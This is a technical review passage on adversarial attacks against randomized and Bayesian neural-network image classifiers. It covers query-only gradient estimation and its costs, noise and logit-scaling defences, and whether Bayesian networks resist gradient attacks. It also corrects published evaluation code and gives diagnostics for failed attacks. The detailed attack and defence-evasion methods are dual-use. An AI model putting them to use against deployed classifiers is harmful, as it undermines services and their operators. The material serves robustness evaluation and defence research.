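Deterministic attacks often stop at the first misclassification, which for a random network may be luck. An image that the network gets wrong on 5% of draws has a 64% chance of at least one error in 20 draws. Sitawarin and colleagues found that AutoAttack, which stops in this way, left 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette, compared with 70.8% for the standard averaged attack. When they counted an image as lost after any single error during AutoAttack's run, accuracy was 77.3%, still higher than under the averaged attack. They therefore computed each perturbation once, classified it in ten runs with fresh draws and reported the average. Athalye and colleagues recommend keeping the most damaging of several attacks for each image. With a random network, the evaluator should choose that attack on one set of draws and score it on another, because otherwise the choice will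 favour lucky errors.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a gradient attack is failing for any reason, including too few samples:

- a single large step works better than many small ones;
- an attack that never uses the gradient works better than one that does;
- random search finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate;
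- an attack with no limit at all leaves some images correctly classified.

The last sign is the easiest to test. If there is no limit on how much the attacker can change the image, the attacker could replace it entirely, so any accuracy that remains is due to a fault in the attack.

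## Attacks that see only a randomized network's outputs

Many classifiers run behind a web service that returns labels and confidence values but keeps the weights private. An attacker who sees only these outputs can't differentiate the network, which rules out both expectation over transformation and the reparametrization estimator. The score-function estimator still works if the attacker samples Gaussian noise and adds it to the input.

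### Applying the score function to added noise

Let F(x) be the output value that the attacker wants to change, such as the confidence in the true label, for an input x with d values. The attacker submits z = x + su, where u is a vector of d independent standard normal draws and s is the probe size. The log-density of z is −‖z − x‖²/(2s²) plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is (z − x)/s², or u/s, so

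∇E[F(x + su)] = E[F(x + su) · u/s].

The right-hand side contains only the network's outputs and the attacker's random draws. The left-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed F, which averages F over Gaussian noise around x. For small s, this gradient is close to that of F.

Without a baseline this estimate is extremely noisy, so the attacker uses antithetic pairs, u and −u:

estimate = [F(x + su) − F(x − su)] · u/(2s).

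Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, applied this two-sided form to image classifiers. They took it from evolution strategies, a family of derivative-free optimization methods, and noted that it amounts to a finite difference along a random direction. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used a version whose probes have entries of +1 or −1 instead of Gaussian draws.

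### The effect of input dimension

Suppose F is linear with gradient g. The two outputs then differ by 2s(g·u), so the estimate is (g·u)u for any probe size, and its mean is g. To get its mean squared length, point the first axis along g:

‖g‖² · E[u₁²(u₁² + … + u_d²)] = ‖g‖² · (3 + d − 1) = (d + 2)‖g‖².

Each pair of queries gives a gradient estimate with an expected squared error of (d + 1)‖g‖², where g is the true gradient and d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the attacker must average 3,073 pairs, or 6,146 queries, to reduce the squared error to ‖g‖². For the two random-weight networks on FashionMNIST, the ratio r of gradient variance to squared gradient length was about 3 and 28. For an attacker without gradients, the ratio on CIFAR-10 is already 3,073 when the network is deterministic.

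Probing one pixel at a time would take 3,072 pairs of queries and give the gradient of a linear function exactly, so random directions are worth using only when the attacker can make far fewer pairs than there are pixels. Rando, Traoré and colleagues (2025) report in *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* that orthogonal directions give better estimates than independent ones for the same number of queries. In the linear case, n orthogonal pairs have a squared error of (d/n − 1)‖g‖², against (d + 1)‖g‖²/n for Gaussian pairs. Orthogonal directions therefore halve the error when there are half as many pairs as pixels, but reduce it by less than 1% with 25 pairs.

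Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries (25 pairs) per step on ImageNet images with 268,203 values each, so by this calculation the cosine between their estimate and the true gradient was about 0.01. They still made a standard classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of the images, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and a median of 11,550 queries.

Such poor estimates can work because the attacker moves every pixel at once. If a step changes each pixel by α according to the sign of an estimate from n pairs, and n is much smaller than d, a linear output changes on average by about

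α‖g‖ · √(2n/π).

The change does not depend on the dimension. A larger image makes each sign less reliable but gives the attacker more pixels to alter, and the two effects cancel. With 25 pairs the change is about 4α‖g‖, a hundredth of what the exact gradient would achieve on these images, and evidently little more than that is enough to fool an undefended classifier.

### Adding the network's own randomness

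Now let the output also vary at random, with variance ν² between two queries at the same input. A remote attacker can't cancel this noise by giving both probes the same random draws. The difference between two answers therefore has an extra variance of 2ν², and multiplying it by u/(2s) adds

dν²/(2s²)

to the squared error of each pair. This is more than the error from dimension whenever the typical change that a probe causes in the output, s‖g‖, is less than about 0.7ν.

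For a CIFAR-10 classifier with ‖g‖ = 5 and an output noise of ν = 0.05, an attacker using the probe size of 0.001 from Ilyas and colleagues needs about 157,000 query pairs to reduce the error in the gradient estimate to the size of the gradient itself. With a probe size of 0.01, 4,600 pairs are enough. The attacker should therefore use the largest probe over which the output is still roughly linear.

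Repeating a query to average out the noise is inefficient. If the attacker with the 0.001 probe makes each query ten times, the number of pairs needed falls to about 18,400, but each pair takes 20 queries, so the total rises from 313,000 to 369,000. Sampling new directions reduces both kinds of error, while repeating queries reduces only the error from the network's noise. For the same reason, a defender gains little against this estimator by making the noise a fixed function of the input, so that identical queries get identical answers.

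*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar bound for a service that answers each query with one of two functions, chosen at random. Rewritten in terms of ν, its noise term is 2dν²/s². This is four times the term above because the paper's estimator compares x + su with x, and these points are half as far apart as x + su and x − su. Its dimension term grows as d² instead of d because it allows for a function that changes at its steepest rate in every direction.

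The simplest defence of this kind, described in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), adds fresh Gaussian noise to each submitted input. The noise has to be small enough to preserve the network's predictions and large enough to make the attacker's gradient estimate inaccurate. If the noise has standard deviation τ per pixel, the output noise of a linear network with gradient g has standard deviation τ‖g‖, and the error of the estimate is multiplied by about 1 + τ²/(2s²), regardless of g.

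*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) makes the stronger claim that finite-difference estimates no longer converge to the true gradient. This holds if the attacker keeps shrinking the probe. If the attacker fixes the probe size and averages over more pairs of queries, the estimate converges to the gradient of a smoothed output, which is usually a good direction for an attack.

### Testing the calculation on input noise

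Random resizing and padding was the first randomized defence defeated by a query attack. Using only output values, Uesato and colleagues reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 36% to under 1% at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Athalye and colleagues also defeated it with gradients.

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, provide enough data to check the calculation. They ran the evolution-strategy attack on four networks, with input noise of 0.01 and 0.02, a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image. Since the attack uses a fixed number of queries per step, noise reduces the average progress of each sign step by a factor of the square root of 1 + τ²/(2s²), and the attack should need more steps in the same proportion. They don't report the probe size, but the first two columns of the table determine its effect, so the third column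 can be used to test the calculation.

| Network | Mean queries, no noise | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | Predicted for 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 347 | 528 | 927 | 869 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 548 | 772 | 1,239 | 1,219 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 395 | 551 | 930 | 865 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,406 | 2,092 | 2,998 | 3,401 |

The predictions are within 7% for the CIFAR-10 networks and 13% too high for ImageNet. This is closer than one would expect from a linear approximation, and some of the agreement may be luck, because the means cover only successful attacks. Between 78% and 89% of attacks succeeded at the higher noise level, compared with at least 99% without noise. With the defence, successful attacks were at most 2.7 times as long, and the networks' ordinary accuracy fell by 0.5 to 4 percentage points.

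### Randomizing the confidence values

Dashtbani and colleagues propose a defence that multiplies all the logits by one random number, drawn anew for each query. Because the number is positive, the top label does not change, so accuracy stays the same. With multipliers between 0.5 and 10, the evolution-strategy attack succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images for ResNet-18 and 58% of ImageNet images for ResNet-50. With this defence, ν depends on how confident the network is, so the formula for constant noise gives no prediction.

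They tested averaging only with Square, an attack that doesn't estimate gradients. It proposes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that appear to lower the loss. It fooled an undefended ResNet-18 on every image, after 115 queries on average. The table shows its success rate within 10,000 queries when the attacker uses one answer per query, or averages 10 or 50 answers to the same query.

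| Defence | Single answers | Average of 10 | Average of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 89.8% | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 79.0% | 74.2% | 91.4% |
| Noise added to the logits | 66.2% | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| Noise added to internal features | 70.9% | 71.6% | 86.6% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 10 | 59.9% | 55.5% | 72.2% |
| Logits scaled by 0.5 to 1,000 | 43.1% | 42.5% | 70.1% |

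The columns come from separate runs on different sets of images, so differences of a few points mean little. Averaging ten answers was no better than spending the same queries on new proposals, but averaging 50 helped against every defence. A search that keeps or rejects each change on one comparison probably gets stuck after an unusually favourable random answer, because typical later answers can't beat it. The pair estimator doesn't compare new answers with an earlier best one, so the argument against repeating its queries doesn't apply to Square. Nobody seems to have tested that argument on the pair estimator itself.

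Dashtbani and colleagues also report that success against the widest scaling stayed at 44.5% as the budget rose from 1,000 to 5,000 queries and reached only 46.2% at 10,000. They interpret this as genuine robustness, but the 70.1% in the last column suggests that the search had stalled.

The widest scaling also makes the confidence scores less useful. Its multipliers of several hundred push the confidence of almost any prediction close to 100%, so a customer learns little from the output beyond the label. Dashtbani and colleagues measured an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.48% for this version, almost exactly the network's error rate of 4.47%, as one would expect if the network gave about 100% confidence to every answer.

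Because averaging removes random noise, Javeri and colleagues instead distort the returned probabilities deterministically, so that the gradient an attacker infers points away from the true one without changing the top label. On an ImageNet transformer with a budget of 1,000 queries, the Square attack succeeded on 33.8% of images. Its success rate fell to 24.0% when it averaged ten answers per input, because the repeated answers were identical and used up the budget.

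Their explanation for the defence's strength is less convincing. In a test on ten CIFAR-10 images, the inferred gradient averaged 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. An attacker who followed it would lose only about a tenth of the progress per step, far less than the estimator loses because of the high dimension. They acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the cause.

### What these defences leave open

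Defences that preserve the top label don't affect an attacker who reads only labels. Ilyas and colleagues attacked with labels alone by adding small random noise to an image 50 times, averaging the target label's rank, and estimating the gradient of that average from pairs as before. The rank changes in jumps, but the score function doesn't need a smooth statistic. The attack succeeded on 90% of images with a median of 2.7 million queries. At the $2.40 per 1,000 queries that one commercial image service charged in 2018, this would cost about $6,500 per image, compared with $28 for the attack that reads confidence values.

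An attacker with the weights can ignore random scaling and run projected gradient ascent on the undefended network. Scaling never changes the label, so any input that fools the undefended network also fools the defended one. In the experiments, Square found such inputs for all four undefended networks on every image it attacked. The defence made these inputs harder to find but did not remove them.

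Noise added to the logits offers no more protection, although the full title of *Output Randomization* (2021) presents randomized outputs as a defence against attackers with and without access to the model. If the noise averages zero and its distribution doesn't depend on the input, the gradient of the expected logits equals the gradient of the clean logits, which an attacker with access to the model can compute exactly in one backward pass. If the noise is in the input or the internal features, the attacker has to average over draws, but the starting r depends only on the network's randomness, not on the number of pixels.

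An attacker without the weights can also build adversarial inputs on a similar network and submit only the finished inputs to the target. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which 18% of targeted inputs made this way fooled a commercial service. Randomizing the target's answers to queries doesn't hinder this attack, because the attacker doesn't query the target while building the inputs.

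## Tests of whether Bayesian neural networks resist gradient attacks

Averaging more samples helps an attacker if a random network's gradient is only noisy, but not if the average itself is zero. In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) claimed that the average is zero for Bayesian neural networks that are very wide and have seen unlimited data, because the input gradients of the networks drawn from the weight posterior cancel, even though an attacker could fool each of those networks on its own.

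### Why the gradients should cancel

The argument starts from the shape of the data. Images of digits fill only a thin sheet of the space of all possible images, which mathematicians call the data manifold. Carbone and colleagues reason in three steps:

1. A wide enough network trained on unlimited data reaches zero loss everywhere on the manifold. The loss is then constant along the manifold, so any gradient must point off it.
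2. For every such network with an off-manifold gradient v, there is another that gives the same outputs on the manifold and has the gradient −v. To construct it, add a function to the original network that is zero on the manifold and slopes the other way off it.
3. The training data can't distinguish the two networks, so with a flat prior they have the same posterior weight, and their gradients cancel.

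Suppose one pixel is black in every training image. The data then don't constrain the weights attached to that pixel, so their posterior equals their prior, which is symmetric around zero. Let the output be x₁ + wx₂, where x₂ is the black pixel and w has a standard deviation of 10, and let its sign decide the label. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, an attacker who knows w and can change x₂ by 0.5 in either direction can flip the label for 84% of draws of w. The output averaged over w stays at 1 for any change to x₂.

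The third step has a gap, because a mirror image for every network does not guarantee that the two groups have equal total probability. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier cancellation result as a conjecture and proves it using Gaussian processes, the distributions over functions that Bayesian networks approach as they get wider. A Gaussian process's average prediction is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training inputs. If the manifold is flat (a linear subspace) and the similarity depends only on dot products, moving the input at right angles to the manifold changes none of the similarities, so the average prediction stays the same. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for a curved manifold.

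Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem does not guarantee robustness. It describes the gradient only at points on the manifold, and an attack leaves the manifold after one step. It also does not limit the variance. In the black-pixel example, if each draw's output is converted to a probability before averaging, changing x₂ by 0.5 lowers the average probability from 0.73 to less than 0.6, although the predicted label stays the same.

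The 2020 version is also partly trivial, because it concerns the gradient of the loss. With a squared-error loss, that gradient is 2(f − y)∇f, which is zero for any individual network that fits its target exactly. With cross-entropy, the loss approaches zero only as the gap between the logits grows to infinity, and its gradient also vanishes in that limit. The 2022 version, about the gradient of the average output, is the substantial claim.

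### Sampling a gradient whose mean is zero

If the mean gradient is g and the variance of a single draw, summed over pixels, is v, the average of S draws has an expected squared length of ‖g‖² + v/S. When g is zero, the length of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√S and its direction is random for every S, so projected gradient ascent takes full steps in a random direction. Lower-variance estimators don't help, because their estimates only get closer to zero.

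A shrinking gradient is weak evidence that the mean is zero. Carbone and colleagues report that the gradient's components approach zero as the number of posterior samples grows, and settle there by about 100 samples. But the formula predicts that any noisy gradient shrinks as samples are added. In the FashionMNIST network with r = 28, where r is v/‖g‖², the gradient's length falls from 5.4 times that of the true mean with one draw to 1.13 times with 100, even though the true mean is not zero.

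Attacks that use only the model's outputs estimate the same vanishing gradient if their probes are tiny. With wide probes, they measure how the average prediction changes some way off the manifold, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

### Experiments in support

Carbone and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with variational inference. They attacked 500 images per network, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 and using 250 posterior samples per gradient. As a control, they randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 0.1. The clean accuracies are approximate.

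| Network | Clean | Random signs | One gradient step | 15 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 95% | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational | 95% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89% | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 92% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

They interpret the random attack's success in three of the four rows as a sign that the gradient has vanished. But by the criteria of Athalye and colleagues, it is a sign that the gradient attack is failing, and it proves that adversarial inputs exist within the limit. The first row doesn't fit a vanishing mean very well either. If the gradient were pure noise, its signs would be random, and the gradient attack should do about as much damage as the random one. Instead it did none, as would happen if the computed gradient were exactly zero and the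 attack left the images unchanged.

Bortolussi and colleagues later tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 units, using 50 posterior samples per gradient and a limit of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, deterministic | 98.4% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 41.0% |
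| Variational inference | 97.4% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 58.1% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 63.9% |

The networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo were the least accurate on clean images and by far the most robust. They also withstood an attack that estimates the gradient from outputs better than the others did. Bortolussi and colleagues checked the theorem more directly on a toy problem whose data lie on a line in the plane. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient perpendicular to the line was 0.013 for one of the Bayesian networks and 0.123 for a deterministic one. The gradient along the line was about 1.2 for that Bayesian network, so the cancellation protects only against perturbations that move points off the line.

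### Averaging more draws

One claim of Bayesian robustness had already failed a test in 2019. Xuanqing Liu and colleagues had proposed Adv-BNN, which trains a Bayesian network on adversarial inputs, and had attacked it with one fresh draw of the weights per step. In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) instead averaged the gradient over several draws at each step. He ran this attack for 150 steps on the published network for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. The network classified each resulting image by averaging over 40 draws.

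| Network | Clean | Limit 0.035, one draw | Limit 0.035, averaged | Limit 0.07, one draw | Limit 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, adversarially trained | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN, trained on averaged attacks | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The deterministic network has no random draws, so a single figure covers both attacks. Under the averaged attack, Adv-BNN lost its whole advantage over the deterministic network. Zimmermann had tuned this deterministic network himself, and it was more robust than the baseline in the original paper. Training on averaged attacks gave slightly better results, but he considers the gain too small to be significant. Problems in the published code kept him from testing other datasets.

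More steps did not make the attack stronger. Many small steps also average out noise, so the original attack's step size was probably too large for gradients this noisy.

### Attacks without the gradient

Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, took the vanishing gradient as given and looked for other ways in. Matthew Wicker and Luca Laurenti had also worked on the original theorem. Their test covered five inference methods, with limits of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. They compared projected gradient ascent with three alternatives:

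- a finite-difference attack, which estimates the gradient from the averaged predictions;
- a surrogate attack, which trains an ordinary network to copy the Bayesian network's predictions and then follows the copy's gradient;
- a genetic algorithm, which starts from random perturbations, keeps those that raise the loss most in random pairings, combines the winners, changes some of them at random and repeats.

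On MNIST, networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo kept about 95% accuracy against the gradient attack. The genetic algorithm fooled them on up to 40% of the images that the gradient attack had failed on. The surrogate attack also beat the gradient attack, but the finite-difference attack did not. The gradient attack alone reduced accuracy to about 10% for networks trained with the crudest approximation to the posterior, which is close to ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST, the genetic algorithm was the best attack only against networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

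These results show that the networks are not robust in the general sense, since some inputs within the limit fool them. They don't show why the gradient attack failed. Its five steps may have been too few. If rounding made the gradient exactly zero, the same pattern would appear, because finite differences of a rounded output are also zero. A surrogate network avoids both problems, and its success suggests that the Bayesian network's class boundaries are not very different from those of an ordinary network. Even so, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks stayed considerably more accurate under attack than ordinary networks usually do.

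### Errors in the published code

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind four papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks and found errors in all of them. In the experiments of Carbone, Bortolussi and their colleagues, they found three:

- The attack averaged the gradients of the losses, whereas the network predicts with an average of probabilities.
- The logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero for a large share of samples.
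- The code applied the softmax function, which converts logits to probabilities, twice.

The second error comes from rounding. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. If the true label's logit exceeds every other by 104 or more, the other labels' probabilities all round to zero, and a gradient computed from those probabilities is exactly zero. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so the attack never changes the image. Feng and colleagues fixed this by dividing the logits by 100 during the attack, which reduces a gap of 150 to 1.5. They then tested the perturbed images on the original network, since rescaling the logits can change the average prediction over several draws.

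The double softmax occurs because a Bayesian network outputs averaged probabilities, while standard attack packages are designed to take logits and apply the softmax themselves. With ten classes, a second softmax puts the true label's value between 0.085 and 0.232, however right or wrong the network is. The package also can't use its numerically stable formula for logits.

After the corrections, the networks failed on MNIST.

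| Inference method | Attack | Published accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Many steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | One step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | Many steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

This comparison overstates the effect of the errors, because Feng and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 and the published figures are for 0.1. A limit of 0.3 is standard for MNIST, and few undefended networks withstand attacks of that size. Feng and colleagues give one comparison at equal limits, for a related method by Wicker and colleagues whose code has the double softmax and averaged gradients. On Fashion-MNIST with a limit of 0.1, a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network kept 40% accuracy under the faulty attack, and Feng and colleagues put the correct figure at around 6%.

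The other two papers had different faults. Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal reported in 2018 that a dropout network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial images of cats and dogs. Their code left a normalization layer in training mode, so the detector could pick up statistics of the batch it was processing. The code also clipped the noisy control images to nearly pure black and white and applied softmax twice. After these errors were corrected, detection was no better than chance. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a penalty during training. Their attack computed its gradient from a single random draw and used a step size of at least 10,000 on pixels that range from 0 to 1, so every step pushed each pixel to one edge of the permitted range. The original attack had already broken the network on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3, leaving 3.6% accuracy, and the corrected attack lowered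 that to 0.04%.

Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains the experiments, but not the theorem itself. The February 2024 version of the paper by Bortolussi and colleagues came out shortly before this critique and doesn't address it. It is unclear whether they have replied since.

### Telling three useless gradients apart

A gradient attack on a Bayesian network can fail because the mean gradient is actually zero, because the attacker averaged too few draws, or because the softmax has saturated and the computer rounds the gradient to zero. All three leave accuracy under attack high, but only the first is related to the theorem.

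Saturation is the easiest problem to detect. The evaluator counts the individual draws whose gradient is exactly zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient, but averaging more draws does not. Feng and colleagues recommend monitoring the gradient throughout the attack, since it can fade after the first few steps.

The cosine between gradients from two independent batches, described earlier, distinguishes a mean gradient of zero from an estimate based on too few draws. The table assumes that a single draw has variance 1 and that the mean gradient has length 0 or 0.1.

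| Draws per batch | Length, zero mean | Length, mean of 0.1 | Cosine between batches, zero mean | Cosine between batches, mean of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.91 |

At 100 draws the lengths are almost the same, but the cosines differ widely. If the cosine stays near zero as the batches grow, while individual draws have clearly nonzero gradients, the mean gradient is probably zero or too small to detect.

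Withstanding a gradient attack doesn't make a network robust. Feng and colleagues suggest attacking a deterministic network with weights taken from the posterior, or several fixed draws, and then testing the resulting inputs on the full network. They also recommend raising the perturbation limit to see whether the attack eventually succeeds. A genetic or surrogate attack serves the same purpose. For a dropout network whose gradient faded during the attack, they switched dropout off for the first stage and aimed the second stage at the network's uncertainty, which brought accuracy down to 2%.

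### Breaking the label

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four inference methods: Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, variational inference over the weights, and a newer version of variational inference that works on the functions the network computes. The attack took 40 steps with ten posterior samples per step, and the networks predicted with 100 samples. They found no need for more attack samples.

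| Network | MNIST, limit 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, limit 0.1 | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.6% | 6.7% | – |
| Dropout | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.2% |
| Variational, weights | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Variational, functions | 0.6% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Deterministic | 1.1% | 8.0% | 4.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are for a larger network, a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy was at least 92% in every case. Feng and colleagues also tried smaller limits and found no significant difference between Bayesian and deterministic networks at those limits either, which answers much of the objection about the limit of 0.3.

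This is strong evidence about Bayesian networks as people build them, but it does not test the limit the theorem describes. For Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on MNIST, Feng and colleagues trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on only 10,000 images to save memory, and they drew 100 posterior samples after discarding 100. They leave open whether larger networks trained this way would be more robust.

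### Breaking the uncertainty

A Bayesian network that mislabels an adversarial input could still be useful if it were uncertain about the label, because the user could reject uncertain predictions. Feng and colleagues measured uncertainty by the entropy of the prediction averaged over draws of the network's weights. This entropy is the sum of uncertainty about the data and uncertainty about the model. If two draws both give the classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, all of it uncertainty about the data. If the second draw reverses the probabilities, the average is 0.5 for each class and the entropy is 0.69. The extra 0.37 is uncertainty about the model, which comes from disagreement between the draws. An attacker can lower the total by making each draw more confident or by making the draws agree.

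Their attack, PGD+, first takes 40 steps that raise the loss on the label the network predicts, so it doesn't need the true label. From there, it takes 40 more steps that lower the entropy, within the same limit around the original image, leaving the network confident in a wrong prediction.

They scored the detectors by mixing equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejecting the most uncertain ones, and averaging the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If every attack succeeds, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one scores 50%, and one that always rejects clean images first scores 12.5%.

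| Network | MNIST, label attack | MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 63.2% | 60.2% | – |
| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 19.7% |
| Variational, weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Variational, functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 20.1% |

Attacking the label alone defeated three of the detectors, because pushing an image far into the wrong class also makes the network confident. Feng and colleagues conclude that all the methods fail, but the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network scored above chance on MNIST, so its uncertainty still carried some information there. It scored only 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

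They also attacked the networks' ability to detect images from outside the training data, such as clothing shown to a digit classifier. They perturbed only these images, to lower the entropy of the network's predictions on them, and the detector then rejected the genuine digits first. On MNIST the detection score fell from about 84% to 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and to between 15% and 20% for the other methods. Arce and colleagues' distribution attack also targets more than the label.

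### Bayesian defences since 2025

Recent work assumes that a Bayesian network has to be trained to be robust. Feng and colleagues objected that earlier attempts, including Adv-BNN, replaced the training data with adversarial inputs and so no longer approximated the posterior of the original model. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) instead includes the attack in the model, as a random process that turns an input x into x′, and assumes that the label depends on x′. The likelihood of a training label is then its average probability over possible attacks, and the resulting posterior is already robust.

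That average is inside a logarithm, which makes it hard to optimize. They replace the logarithm of the average with the average of the logarithms, which is never larger, and train the network by variational inference on this lower bound. Both the weights and the attacked inputs are differentiable functions of noise drawn from a fixed distribution, so the reparametrization estimator gives the gradient. The bound is close to the objective of earlier methods, except that the attacks are random, so the method differs from earlier ones more in its probabilistic model than in its training.

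They tested the method on MNIST with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 2. The attack in the last column used 50 gradient steps.

| Training of the Bayesian network | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% |
| Conventional adversarial training | 87% | 14% |
| One-step attacks plus Gaussian noise | 96% | 67% |
| Mixture of several random attacks | 97% | 70% |
| Attacks generated by a second network | 96% | 60% |

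Conventional adversarial training, the version with noisy one-step attacks and the version with generated attacks all used clean inputs for half of the training data. Training only on attacked inputs lowered clean accuracy to 84% with noisy one-step attacks and to 59% with generated ones. The conventional version used one-step attacks without noise, so the third row suggests that the noise alone accounted for about 50 points. A baseline trained on multi-step attacks would probably have been much harder to beat.

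They also report results against PGD+, but the second stage of their version raises the entropy, where the original lowers it. This makes the prediction more uncertain again. The undefended network kept 53% accuracy against their version, compared with 6% against the plain attack, so those results provide little evidence about confident mistakes.

The same paper tests a prediction-time defence that infers the clean input by comparing the attacked one with the training images. The better of two versions kept 81% accuracy under the 50-step attack, but it reached only 89% on clean images and needs the whole training set in memory. On the wine data, the undefended network's prediction error rose from 0.75 to 15.2 under attack, while the error of the network trained against generated attacks rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

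For linear models, *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds a robust posterior from an adversarial version of the negative log-likelihood, and derives guarantees on how well both the robust and the ordinary posterior perform on new data under attack.
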